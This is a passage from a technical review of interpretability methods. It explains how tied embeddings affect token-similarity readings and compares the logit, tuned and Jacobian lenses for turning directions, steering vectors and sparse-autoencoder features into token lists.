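If an optimal model gives tokens u and v the same probability in every context, their logits must also be equal, so h · (u_u − u_v) = 0 for every final vector h. If the final vectors span the whole space, u_u − u_v must be zero, so the two output vectors are identical.

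The strict definition excludes words that differ in frequency, as real words with similar uses often do. Bertolotti and Cazzola mention a looser version in which one token is always a fixed number of times as probable as the other. The same algebra gives h · (u_u − u_v) = c, where c is the logarithm of that ratio. If the final vectors h span the space, at most one vector w has a dot product of 1 with all of them, so the difference must be c w. The output vectors of all such pairs therefore differ along the same line, whatever the tokens mean. This is another reason to expect a common direction for frequency in the output matrix.

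The input side is harder to analyse because it depends on what the layers do. Bertolotti and Cazzola prove a bound on the distance between the input vectors of semantically equivalent tokens, for a model with one simplified attention layer. The bound is twice the norm of a matrix that contains the token vectors, minimised over contexts. It is weak because, under the usual matrix norms, the triangle inequality makes it hold for any two tokens, equivalent or not. Support for the input claim therefore comes mainly from their experiment.

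In one experiment, one-layer transformers with tied and untied embeddings were trained to fill in a missing digit in a seven-digit binary string, given a marker for whether the digits add up to an even or odd number. Each digit had two interchangeable symbols. The two symbols for 1 were equally common, but one symbol for 0 appeared nine times as often as the other. In the untied model, the input vectors for both pairs moved closer together, but only the output vectors for the two 1s did. In the tied model, the vectors for the two 1s converged faster, but the distance between those for the two 0s was unstable, and accuracy was slightly lower. The experiment illustrates the conflict between the matrix's input and output roles, but it used only seven symbols and vectors of four numbers, so it doesn't show how large the conflict is in real language.

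Bertolotti and Cazzola suggest that natural language satisfies the hypothesis only loosely, so tying may help early in training, when a model learns coarse relations, and hurt later. Batley and Saha (2026) partly tested this in *Leviathan* by training a tied model with 407 million parameters and an untied version with 611 million on the same 8.4 billion tokens. The untied model's loss was 0.178 nats higher after 0.26 billion tokens but only 0.017 higher at the end (2.801 against 2.784). The gap narrowed, as the suggestion predicts, but the untied model's loss never fell below the tied model's. Luo and colleagues also found that a tied model with 142 million parameters had a slightly lower loss than its untied version. Both results come from single runs of small models, so they do not contradict the advice of Lopardo and colleagues to untie larger ones. They do show that a bias towards the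 output need not make a model worse overall.

### Reading distances in a tied matrix

The main consequence for interpretation is that two nearby rows in a tied matrix probably belong to tokens that the model predicts in similar contexts, but those tokens may have different effects as input. For example, " a" and " an" fit after much the same words, but different words follow them. " The" and " the" have similar effects on the next word but usually occur in different parts of a sentence. A matrix shaped only by prediction would place " a" and " an" closer together than one shaped only by input use, and " The" and " the" further apart. A real tied matrix lies somewhere in between.

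Tokens with similar vectors can have opposite meanings. Bertolotti and Cazzola use "empty" and "full" as an example. As outputs, both words fit after "the glass of water is half", and as inputs, both make "glass" or "cup" a likely guess if that word is missing instead. The input and output roles therefore both favour similar vectors for these words, despite their opposite meanings.

*Kronecker Embeddings* found that tokens cluster by spelling in both tied and untied models, so a list of similarly spelled tokens is not a sign of output bias.

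Judging the size of a cosine also requires a baseline from the same model. *Representational Capacity* set a rough threshold for meaningful similarity at two standard deviations above the mean cosine between token vectors. This threshold was 0.208 for the tied Qwen3-4B and 0.060 for the untied Qwen3-8B, so a cosine of 0.15 would be below the threshold in the 4B model but well above it in the 8B model. Most models with high thresholds were tied, but tying does not fully explain the difference. In the tied Gemma 3 models, the threshold was 0.416 at 270 million parameters and 0.074 at 27 billion.

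## Turning a direction into a list of tokens

Reading a direction as tokens takes five steps:

1. Choose a vector v.
2. Apply the final normalisation to it, apply only part of it, or leave it out.
3. Multiply by W_U, which in a tied model is W_Eᵀ. This gives one score per token.
4. Sort the tokens by score.
5. Read the top and the bottom of the list.

The calculation is only a matrix multiplication and a sort, but most of the steps involve choices that can change the list.

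### From hidden states to weights

The method became popular through a blog post about GPT-2. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the residual-stream vector after each layer and converted it into token scores as if it were the final one. The post called this the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

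LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

This is the prediction the model would make from h if all the remaining layers added nothing.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, the earliest layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. In later layers, the guesses moved towards the final prediction, often coming close to it well before the last layer. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" at first and a comma by the end (the correct token was "billion"). The current input token almost never ranked first, even though the stream starts with that token's vector. nostalgebraist cautioned that the activations probably contain other information that token scores don't reveal.

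A model's weights, unlike its hidden states, do not depend on the text, so a researcher can read them without running the model. Researchers first did this with feed-forward blocks, which compute f(x Kᵀ) V. Each row of K is a key that the block compares with the incoming vector x, and the corresponding row of V is a value that the block adds to the stream, scaled by the result of that comparison. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that keys respond to recognisable patterns in text and that values make certain output tokens more likely. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated each value as a small update to the token scores and found that many values promote a concept people can recognise.

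*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this to all the weight matrices, mainly in GPT-2 medium. An attention head has a matrix W_VO that turns what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another. The product W_E W_VO W_Eᵀ has one score for every pair of tokens, which estimates how much attending to one token raises the other's logit. The top pairs for one head included "on" with "behalf" and "during" with "periods". Another head paired "McC" with "McCain" and "Marsh" with "Marshall".

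Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from 384, so the examples don't show how common readable heads are. They also limited their feed-forward examples to key–value pairs whose top 100 tokens overlapped by at least 15%, which was true of only about 5% of all pairs.

Dar and colleagues also tested whether the lists relate to the model's behaviour. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and took the most active weight vectors in each layer. The top tokens of these vectors included more of the top 100 tokens from that layer's output than from a randomly chosen output. The lists are therefore related to what the weights do on real text, although doing better than a random match is an easy test to pass.

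### Preparing the vector

The vector has to be one that the model adds to the residual stream, which is easy to get wrong. Gemma 3, for example, normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the stream. This normalisation has its own learned gain, so a vector taken from the block's output should be multiplied by that gain before it is turned into tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether to apply the final normalisation. Dar and colleagues applied it to hidden states but not to weights, arguing that it changes only a vector's magnitude and reporting that leaving it out worked well in practice. The division does change only the magnitude, but the gain can reorder the tokens, as the toy vocabulary showed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also left the normalisation out when reading steering vectors, which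 are fixed vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) applied it to the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders.

Applying the whole normalisation to a direction on its own creates two problems. The division brings every direction to the same size, so a weak write gets scores as large as a strong one. In GPT-2, LayerNorm's offset b also contributes b · e_t to the score of token t whatever the direction is. Tokens whose vectors point along b then move up in every list. (Gemma's RMSNorm has no offset.)

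For a direction, it is better to apply only the gain from the normalisation and, in models with LayerNorm, to subtract the mean as well. A complete hidden state should go through the whole normalisation, because the model does the same to its final vector.

### Dot product or cosine

The choice of measure can matter more than the normalisation. In the toy vocabulary, take v = (1, 0) and leave the gain aside:

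| | Dot product with v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 2 | 0.555 |
| "ice" | 1 | 0.981 |
| "frost" | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| "dog" | −0.5 | −0.447 |

Ranking the tokens by dot product gives the order "the", "ice", "frost", "dog", while ranking them by cosine gives "frost", "ice", "the", "dog". "The" ranks first by dot product only because its vector is so long.

The dot product is the right measure of what a write does, because the model doesn't divide by the length of a token's vector at the output. Suppose a layer adds v to the final vector (0, 1). The logit of "the" rises from 3 to 5, and its probability rises from 80% to 95%. The logit of "ice" also rises, by 1, but its probability falls from 4.9% to 2.1% because "the" has gained more. The write more than halves the probability of each cold word, although the cosine ranking alone would suggest that it makes them more likely.

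Cosine answers the question "what does this resemble?". It ignores length, so tokens with long vectors don't crowd into the lists of directions they have little to do with. There is also a reason in the model's own arithmetic. The attention and feed-forward blocks normalise the stream before they read it. In a model with RMSNorm and no added position vectors, a component of the first attention block that reads along v receives

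√d (v · e_t) / ‖e_t‖

from token t, again without the gain. This is the cosine multiplied by √d and the length of v, both of which are the same for every token. At the input, cosine therefore predicts which tokens the component responds to most strongly.

A researcher who wants to know both things needs two lists, even in a tied model. The length of v doesn't affect the order of either list.

### Centring the token vectors

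Some researchers subtract the average token vector before comparing. This average has no effect on the model's predictions at the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that adding the same vector to every output vector leaves the softmax unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally.

For a single direction, centring shifts every dot product by the same amount, so the order of the tokens doesn't change. In the toy example, the average embedding is (0.85, 1.075), and the scores for v = (1, 0) become 1.15 for "the", 0.15 for "ice", 0.05 for "frost" and −1.35 for "dog". Centred scores are easier to interpret because their sign shows whether a token gains more or less than the average token.

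Centring changes the angles, so it can change the order of the cosines. In the example they become 0.513 for "the", 0.169 for "ice", 0.051 for "frost" and −0.998 for "dog", which moves "the" from third place to first. The effect is extreme here because one long vector dominates an average of only four vectors. But earlier studies cited by Dar and colleagues found that real embedding matrices are also spread unevenly across directions, so calculating cosines both ways is worthwhile. In a tied model, centring is harder to justify for input readings than for output readings, because the average vector enters the stream at the input and the layers can use it.

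Subtracting the average embedding also changes dot-product rankings when searching from tokens to directions, because each direction has a different dot product with the average embedding. To find feed-forward values related to measurement, Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens such as "cm", "kg" and "inches" and ranked the values by their dot product with the result. The results were easier to interpret when they subtracted the average embedding first.

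### How much of the list to read

There is no standard length for a token list. Published readings vary in this as well as in the normalisation:

| Reading | Vector | Final normalisation | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist | Hidden states | Applied, without the learned gain and offset | Top token, plus ranks of chosen tokens |
| Dar and colleagues | Weights | Left out | 50 pairs per head, 100 per feed-forward vector |
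| Wang and colleagues | Steering vectors | Left out | 10 |
| Arad and colleagues | SAE decoder vectors | Applied | 20 |

Short lists are quick to check, but they can miss a clear signal. In nostalgebraist's plots, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands in later layers. That is too low for any list in the table, but still higher than the rank of around 25,000 expected by chance in a vocabulary of 50,257. Looking up a particular token's rank is therefore a better test of whether a direction involves it than checking whether it appears near the top.

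The bottom of the list shows the tokens whose logits drop most when the vector is added. How much these tokens matter depends on where the vector came from. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so a feature's top tokens are the ones it raises. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, so the interesting tokens could be at either end.

Weight changes can also be read as tokens. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then read the difference between the new and old weights. Often either the difference or its negative gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". They called it curious that this happened in the weights that read from the stream but not in those that write to it. One possible reason is that the last layers' output went to a new classifier instead of the unembedding,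 so there was less reason for changes in the weights that write to the stream to align with token vectors.

### Spelling variants and word fragments

A list of 20 tokens can contain far fewer than 20 different words. For one Gemma 2 feature in Arad and colleagues' paper, the top five tokens were "hair" and "Hair", each with and without a leading space, and "hairs". Another feature's top five were all forms of "primary".

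One way to remove near-duplicates is to ignore case and leading spaces, keep the best-scoring form of each word, and continue down the ranking until the list has enough different words. This shows more of the direction's range but removes information about which forms scored highly. If only capitalised forms rank highly, for example, the direction may have more to do with the start of a sentence than with the word's meaning. The safest approach is to rank the full vocabulary first and group the variants only for display.

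Word fragments are harder to interpret because they often look like noise. One head in GPT-2 medium had top pairs such as "R" with "senal", "G" with "vernment" and "W" with "nesday". Dar and colleagues recognised that it linked the first letter of a word to its last token, as in "arsenal", "government" and "Wednesday". A filter that kept only whole words would have hidden this pattern.

Some fragments are readable only with the preceding text. In *interpreting GPT*, the model's prediction after "an aut" was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". A direction has no preceding text, so a reader has to work out which longer words contain the fragment.

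For some lists, Dar and colleagues kept only tokens that occur in a set of film reviews. This removes web debris such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", a GPT-2 token that appeared in one of their unfiltered lists. But it also removes tokens for subjects film reviewers don't write about, so a reader needs to know which filter produced a list.

### Is the ordinary inner product the right one?

Dot products and cosines both depend on the ordinary geometry of the vectors. Park and colleagues argue that training gives no reason to expect this geometry to be meaningful. An invertible linear map can change the angles between the output vectors without changing any probability, as long as the final vectors change to compensate. The same is true in word-embedding models with two matrices.

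Reading a write by its dot products with the token vectors is safe, because matching changes to the write and the token vectors cancel out. The changes can still alter comparisons between vectors of the same kind, such as two token vectors, or a token vector and a direction averaged from other token vectors. Tying leaves less freedom to make such changes, because the altered token vectors would also become the model's input, but in principle the layers could compensate.

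Park and colleagues propose a different inner product for such comparisons. They start from concepts that can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Directions for independent concepts should be at right angles. If such concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, one suitable choice is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

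where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This gives less weight to directions in which token vectors vary a lot. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions allow a whole class of inner products and that they have no principle for preferring this one.

For v = (1, 0) and the centred toy vectors, this measure gives 0.85 for "ice", 0.74 for "frost", 0.67 for "the" and −2.27 for "dog". The top-ranked token is "the" by dot product, "frost" by cosine and "ice" by this measure.

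Park and colleagues tested their proposal on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, each defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen". For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. They also multiplied the male-to-female direction by Cov(u)⁻¹ and added the result to the final vector after "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king", as their theory predicts.

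Most of the 27 directions were also nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but this is weaker evidence than the steering result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and a related paper, reports that such orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. The steering result does not depend on orthogonality being rare.

The covariance correction also has a practical drawback for making token lists. Dar and colleagues compared multiplying by the plain embedding matrix with using its pseudo-inverse, which applies nearly the same correction without centring. With the pseudo-inverse, the scores of two vectors over the whole vocabulary reproduce their dot product exactly, but people read only the top of a list. For pairs of random vectors, they kept the 1,000 largest scores for one vector in each pair and measured how well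 the result matched the true dot product. The agreement was 0.83 with the plain matrix and only 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The gap largely disappeared for real hidden states, and the pseudo-inverse did better when they kept many more tokens. The test measures how much of a vector's information a shortened list keeps, not whether the top tokens are the right ones.

The question remains open. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on Park and colleagues' result, subtracting a constant vector and applying a linear map before taking the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the idea that concepts are directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For a question about resemblance, it therefore makes sense to compute both the cosine and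 covariance-corrected lists and put more trust in tokens that rank highly in both.

### Steering vectors for risk and caution

Wang and colleagues used token lists to investigate out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model learns a general fact that isn't stated in any of its training examples. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in various invented scenarios, without labelling any option as safe. Afterwards, the model could identify itself as cautious, while another version trained on the risky options could identify itself as risk-seeking.

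The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Wang and colleagues restricted LoRA to the feed-forward block of a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the block's output at different tokens. These vectors almost all lay along the same line, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, so the fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector. To extract it, Wang and colleagues scaled the vectors from 20 tokens to length 1, averaged them, multiplied the average by the unembedding matrix and read the top ten tokens.

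For the safety vector at layer 22, six of the ten tokens mean lowering or reduction, in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada, Russian and English. Two are "cautious" and "cautions". The other two are "clarinet" and a Hindi token translated as "if, when". The Russian token, "пони", is a fragment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which translated the list, treated it as the beginning of a word for lowering, but on its own it means "pony".

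Wang and colleagues describe many of these tokens as related to caution, which is a generous reading because most of them are about reduction in general. A reader who didn't know what the model had learned might have interpreted them differently.

They repeated the reading for the risk and safety vectors at layers 20 to 29 and judged by hand how many of the top ten tokens fitted the concept. Single-layer fine-tuning worked best at about layer 22. In later layers, the share of fitting tokens fell roughly in step with the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. They also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA, and these gave token lists that were less readable overall but still contained many fitting tokens.

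The scores in the safety list are only 0.07 to 0.08. The paper calls them both logits and cosine similarities. If they are cosines, even the top token accounts for less than 1% of the vector's squared length. Gemma 3 12B has vectors of 3,840 numbers and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so if the token vectors pointed in random directions, the highest cosine with an arbitrary vector would be about 0.07. The evidence that the safety vector is meaningful therefore comes from the shared meaning of its top tokens, not from the size of their scores. That shared meaning is weaker evidence than six independent matches would be, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors and therefore score high together.

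The method did not produce readable lists for the other tasks. In one, the model had to identify a code-named city from its distances and directions to other cities. For Tokyo, the top tokens included "teger", "URI" and "engender", and the highest score was 0.072, almost the same as in the safety list. Fine-tuning at layer 15 still helped the model identify Tokyo, so a vector can be useful even when its token list is unreadable. The choice of layer may partly explain the unreadable lists. The best layer was 15 for Tokyo and 2 for a task about the function 3x + 2, both earlier than the layers that gave readable lists for risk and safety.

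## Adjusting the reading to the layer

The unreadable lists for Tokyo and for the function 3x + 2 came from tasks that worked best in fairly early layers. Vectors farther from the output are harder to read as tokens for two reasons. The residual stream still contains the input token's vector, which can dominate a tied model's token list. Earlier layers may also use different coordinates from the final layer, the only layer whose output the unembedding is normally applied to.

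### The echo of the input token

In a tied model, the starting vector e_a of the current token a contributes its squared length, e_a · e_a, to that token's score in the logit lens. If the layers have added little that opposes e_a, the current token can have the highest score.

Suppose that in the toy vocabulary the current token is "the", with vector (2, 3), and the layers have added (3, −2). The stream is now (5, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, the scores are:

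| | "the" | "ice" | "frost" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream, (5, 1) | 13 | 5.2 | 4.6 | −1.5 |
| Additions only, (3, −2) | 0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −3.5 |

The layers have added information about cold, but the logit lens returns "the", which is the current token. Someone who read this as a prediction would wrongly conclude that the model expects another "the" to follow.

Belrose and colleagues found this pattern in BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and in OPT-125M, a small model that Meta released the same year. In both, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They illustrate this with one passage per model and don't discuss weight tying, but the parameter counts show that both models are tied. The 560-million-parameter BLOOM has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens. Its layers therefore have about 302 million parameters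 and one embedding matrix has 257 million, for a total of 559 million. A second matrix would bring the total to 816 million. For OPT-125M, the total is 125 million with one matrix and 164 million with two.

Tying makes the echo possible but doesn't guarantee it. GPT-2 is also tied, but nostalgebraist found that the input token almost never ranked first there, possibly because GPT-2's early layers cancel or outweigh the starting vector. In an untied model the corresponding score is e_a · u_a, which should be small at first because the two vectors are nearly orthogonal. No one in this comparison trained the same model with and without tying, so the link between tying and the echo is inferred from the arithmetic.

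A researcher can test for an echo by subtracting the starting vector (multiplied by √d in Gemma) from the stream and reading the result again. If the current token drops out of the list, it was an echo, and if it stays, the layers added it. The problem mainly affects complete hidden states, since steering vectors and SAE decoder vectors don't have a starting vector mixed in.

### Drifting coordinates

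The second problem also affects untied models. Suppose a middle layer of the toy model represents cold as (0.5, 1), and a later layer rotates this by 90 degrees to (1, −0.5), the direction that raises "ice" and "frost". A direct reading at the middle layer gives 4 for "the", 0.75 for "dog", 0.7 for "ice" and 0.55 for "frost", so it doesn't reveal that the layer represents cold.

To look for such changes, Belrose and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, an untied model. This matrix describes which directions vary most and which vary together. Two very high-variance dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With these excluded, the matrices became steadily less alike as the distance between layers grew. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it, which is a problem for a method that treats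 every layer as the final one.

The drift is gradual enough that direct readings sometimes work. When the same researchers removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B, only the loss of the first layer did serious damage. Neighbouring layers must therefore use similar coordinates, or the layer after the removed one could not have read the stream correctly.

The logit lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo 2.7B, another tied model. They averaged the token probabilities from the lens and from the model's final output over a large amount of text, then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so a typical token in the model's predictions got 16 to 32 times less average probability from the lens than from the model. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia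 models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

One likely cause is that the later layers add vectors whose average isn't zero. The logit lens leaves out these vectors and therefore their average, which the model may rely on as a constant. nostalgebraist tried to reduce the problem by skipping every later layer except the last. This helped only partly for GPT-Neo. On a passage about neural networks, the top tokens made no sense before layer 21 of 32.

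### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both the missing average and the change of coordinates. For each layer ℓ, Belrose and colleagues learn a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ and apply them before the ordinary logit lens:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

A_ℓ can rotate, stretch and shear the space, and b_ℓ represents the average of what the remaining layers add. In the toy example, the right A turns (0.5, 1) back into (1, −0.5). The language model stays frozen.

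Training minimises the divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities, averaged over ordinary text. The target is the model's prediction, not the actual next token, so predicting the text better than the model does would not reduce the divergence.

The correction keeps the existing unembedding, so for GPT-2 small it adds only about 590,000 parameters per layer, compared with 38.6 million per layer for new unembeddings. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of corrections took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. A set trained for LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence.

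The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity in every model family tested, including BLOOM, where direct readings had mostly failed.

To read a single direction v this way, one should use A_ℓ without b_ℓ, because b_ℓ is the same for every direction and would push the same tokens up every list. Token t's score is then u_t · (A_ℓ v). In a tied model, this correction separates two readings that would otherwise coincide. The score e_t · (A_ℓ v) estimates which tokens the direction helps to predict, while e_t · v still shows which input embeddings it resembles.

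### Does the model use what the lens finds?

A trained map may find information that the model never uses. For example, an early vector might indicate that the text is a question about colours. The map could learn that "red" is a common answer and rank it first, although the model hasn't yet computed an answer.

Belrose and colleagues offered two causal tests in reply. In the first, they looked for the directions on which the tuned lens depends most. They erased a direction by setting each vector's component along it to the average, then measured how much the lens's output changed. They found the most influential direction, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and on the model was 0.89. No direction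 had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

The second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. The researchers took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced a vector's content along them with content from another text. In Pythia 160M, the two outputs changed more similarly with the tuned lens than with the logit lens at every layer, and more similarly in later layers than in early ones.

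These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on directions the model doesn't use. They don't show that the model has already computed the answer the lens gives, because a direction that encodes only the topic, such as colours, would also pass the first test.

The evidence for single weight vectors is weaker. In Pythia 125M, Belrose and colleagues scored each token list by the average similarity between its tokens, measured with a separate set of word-piece vectors. For the rows that feed-forward blocks write to the stream, the average score was 0.080 with the logit lens and 0.163 with the tuned lens. Randomly shuffled weights scored 0.069 and 0.153, so almost all of the gain came from the tuned lens making any list look more coherent. Belrose and colleagues report that the gap between real and random weights was consistently larger with the tuned lens, but in their figures this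 holds for only five of eight kinds of vector, and not for these rows. In larger models both lenses did poorly.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, calculates the correction from how the model responds to small changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

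If a vector h at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, the final vectors at that position and all later ones change too. For small changes the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens uses the average of these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The readout multiplies h by J_ℓ and then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. For a direction v, the score of token t is u_t · (J_ℓ v). This score estimates how much adding a little of v would raise the logit of t, at the current position or a later one, in an average context. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

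The Jacobian includes the response of later layers, so in principle it can also reduce the echo in tied models. If those layers usually remove the input token's vector, the averaged Jacobian includes that removal. The method needs no training, but each text requires one backward pass per coordinate of the stream, with many run at once in practice. Averages over as few as ten texts did better than the other two lenses.

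Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which the model must work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from the description to "spider" and then to "8". They scored each lens based on how high the intermediate concept ranked in its token lists. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens came last.

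The tuned lens failed to recover intermediate concepts because it is trained to match the model's next-token prediction. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed, while the tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from 38% of the model's depth onwards. On two sets of prompts where the next token was only a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts. Of the three lenses, it was the best at matching the model's next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

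The inventors of the Jacobian lens chose these prompts for their unspoken intermediate steps, so the comparison favours a method designed to find them. The interventions are stronger evidence. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such prompts, these exchanges gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

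How much the lens matters depends on the layer. With depth given as a percentage, Gurnee and colleagues found four ranges in Sonnet 4.5:

| Depth | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | None of the three gives meaningful token lists |
| 38–58% | The Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts; the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | The logit lens increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens; the tuned lens tends to show the coming output |
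| Above 92% | All three converge on the next token |

In the first range, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ. Its better predictions there were therefore mostly a fixed guess that ignored the input. Reading a direction through A_ℓ alone would give nearly the same token list as the logit lens. If this also holds for OLMo-1B, the gap between its tied and untied versions under the tuned lens is weak evidence of how much information their early vectors contain.

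### Which vectors can be put into words?

Every vector produces a token list under the Jacobian lens, as it does under the logit lens, so Gurnee and colleagues use a stricter test for whether a vector can be put into words. Each token has its own direction at a given layer, and they measure how much of the vector they can rebuild by adding a few of these directions with positive weights, usually no more than 25 directions. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. The test needs a limit on the number of directions because there are far more tokens than dimensions, so without one the token directions could generally build any vector.

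By this measure, most of a model's internal activity can't be put into single words. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the residual stream's variance. Even for vectors that represent a named concept, the median share was only 6–7%.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each item's vector into the part inside the J-space and the rest, scaled both to the same size, and tried to replace the chosen item with another using each part separately. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space part, but in only 5% with the rest, which held over 90% of the variance. Some link between the J-space and the output is expected, since the lens is built from effects on the output. The results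 for intermediate steps are more informative, because the model was not going to say the word that was changed.

A readable vector can be present without affecting how the model does the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language the model named, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

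Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders. They measured how sharply each feature's token scores peak using excess kurtosis, which is high when a few scores stand far above the rest. One feature for numerical limits had a value of 20.9, and its top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish fragment "lím". A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop had a value of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated. At the best depth, about 15% of all features passed the threshold. This figure excludes features that mainly promote the very next token, which also have sharply peaked scores.

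An unreadable list doesn't show that a feature is meaningless. Many of the features with flat scores tracked syntax or formatting, which no single token names well. Others may represent concepts whose names take several tokens. In one test, the Jacobian lens showed the concept of blackmail only as the fragment "black".

For longer names, Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens that doesn't use the unembedding. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the model's hidden states just before the word was due, and subtracted the average for all words. They then multiplied the difference by an inverse covariance matrix, much as Park and colleagues do for token vectors. This gives one direction per word, however many tokens the word has. The lens read "blackmail" correctly, and its success rate stayed roughly constant for words of one to four tokens. However, it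 needs a few hundred passages per word and a word list chosen in advance, and it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't check whether the models' input and output embeddings are tied. The method works either way, and the researchers have released code for applying it to open models. The percentages of readable vectors and the boundaries between layers could well differ in those models.

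### Choosing a lens

The right reading depends first on the question and then on the layer:

| Question | Reading | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens does this direction resemble? | Cosine with W_E, uncorrected | First layers; later ones may use other coordinates |
| Which scores does this write change directly? | Dot product with W_U, with the final gain | Any layer, but later layers' responses are left out |
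| What will the model predict next? | Tuned lens | Any layer, though early readings may be mostly a fixed guess |
| Which concept is the model using but not about to say? | Jacobian lens | Middle layers; the logit lens is a cheap substitute in the later ones |

If only the logit lens is available, its token lists are most reliable in roughly the last third of the model. A researcher can easily check this boundary on a new model by computing the Jacobian lens from about ten texts and finding the layer where the two lenses begin to give similar lists. Whichever lens researchers choose, they should also pass some random directions through it, since a learned correction can make even random directions produce token lists that look coherent.

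## Reading both sides of a sparse-autoencoder feature

An SAE feature has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that it writes, so a researcher can make a token list from each. A single list may describe only what activates the feature or only what the feature writes, and it may be unclear which.

### Two vectors, two token lists

Liu and Deng compare each vector with the matrix at its own end of the model. Write r_i for the encoder vector of feature i and d_i for its decoder vector. The two sets of scores are

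input scores = r_i W_Eᵀ

output scores = FinalNorm(d_i) W_U

The input score of token t is r_i · e_t. If the score is high and the stream still contains e_t, that embedding pushes the feature towards firing. The output score estimates how much the feature directly raises the logit of t when it fires.

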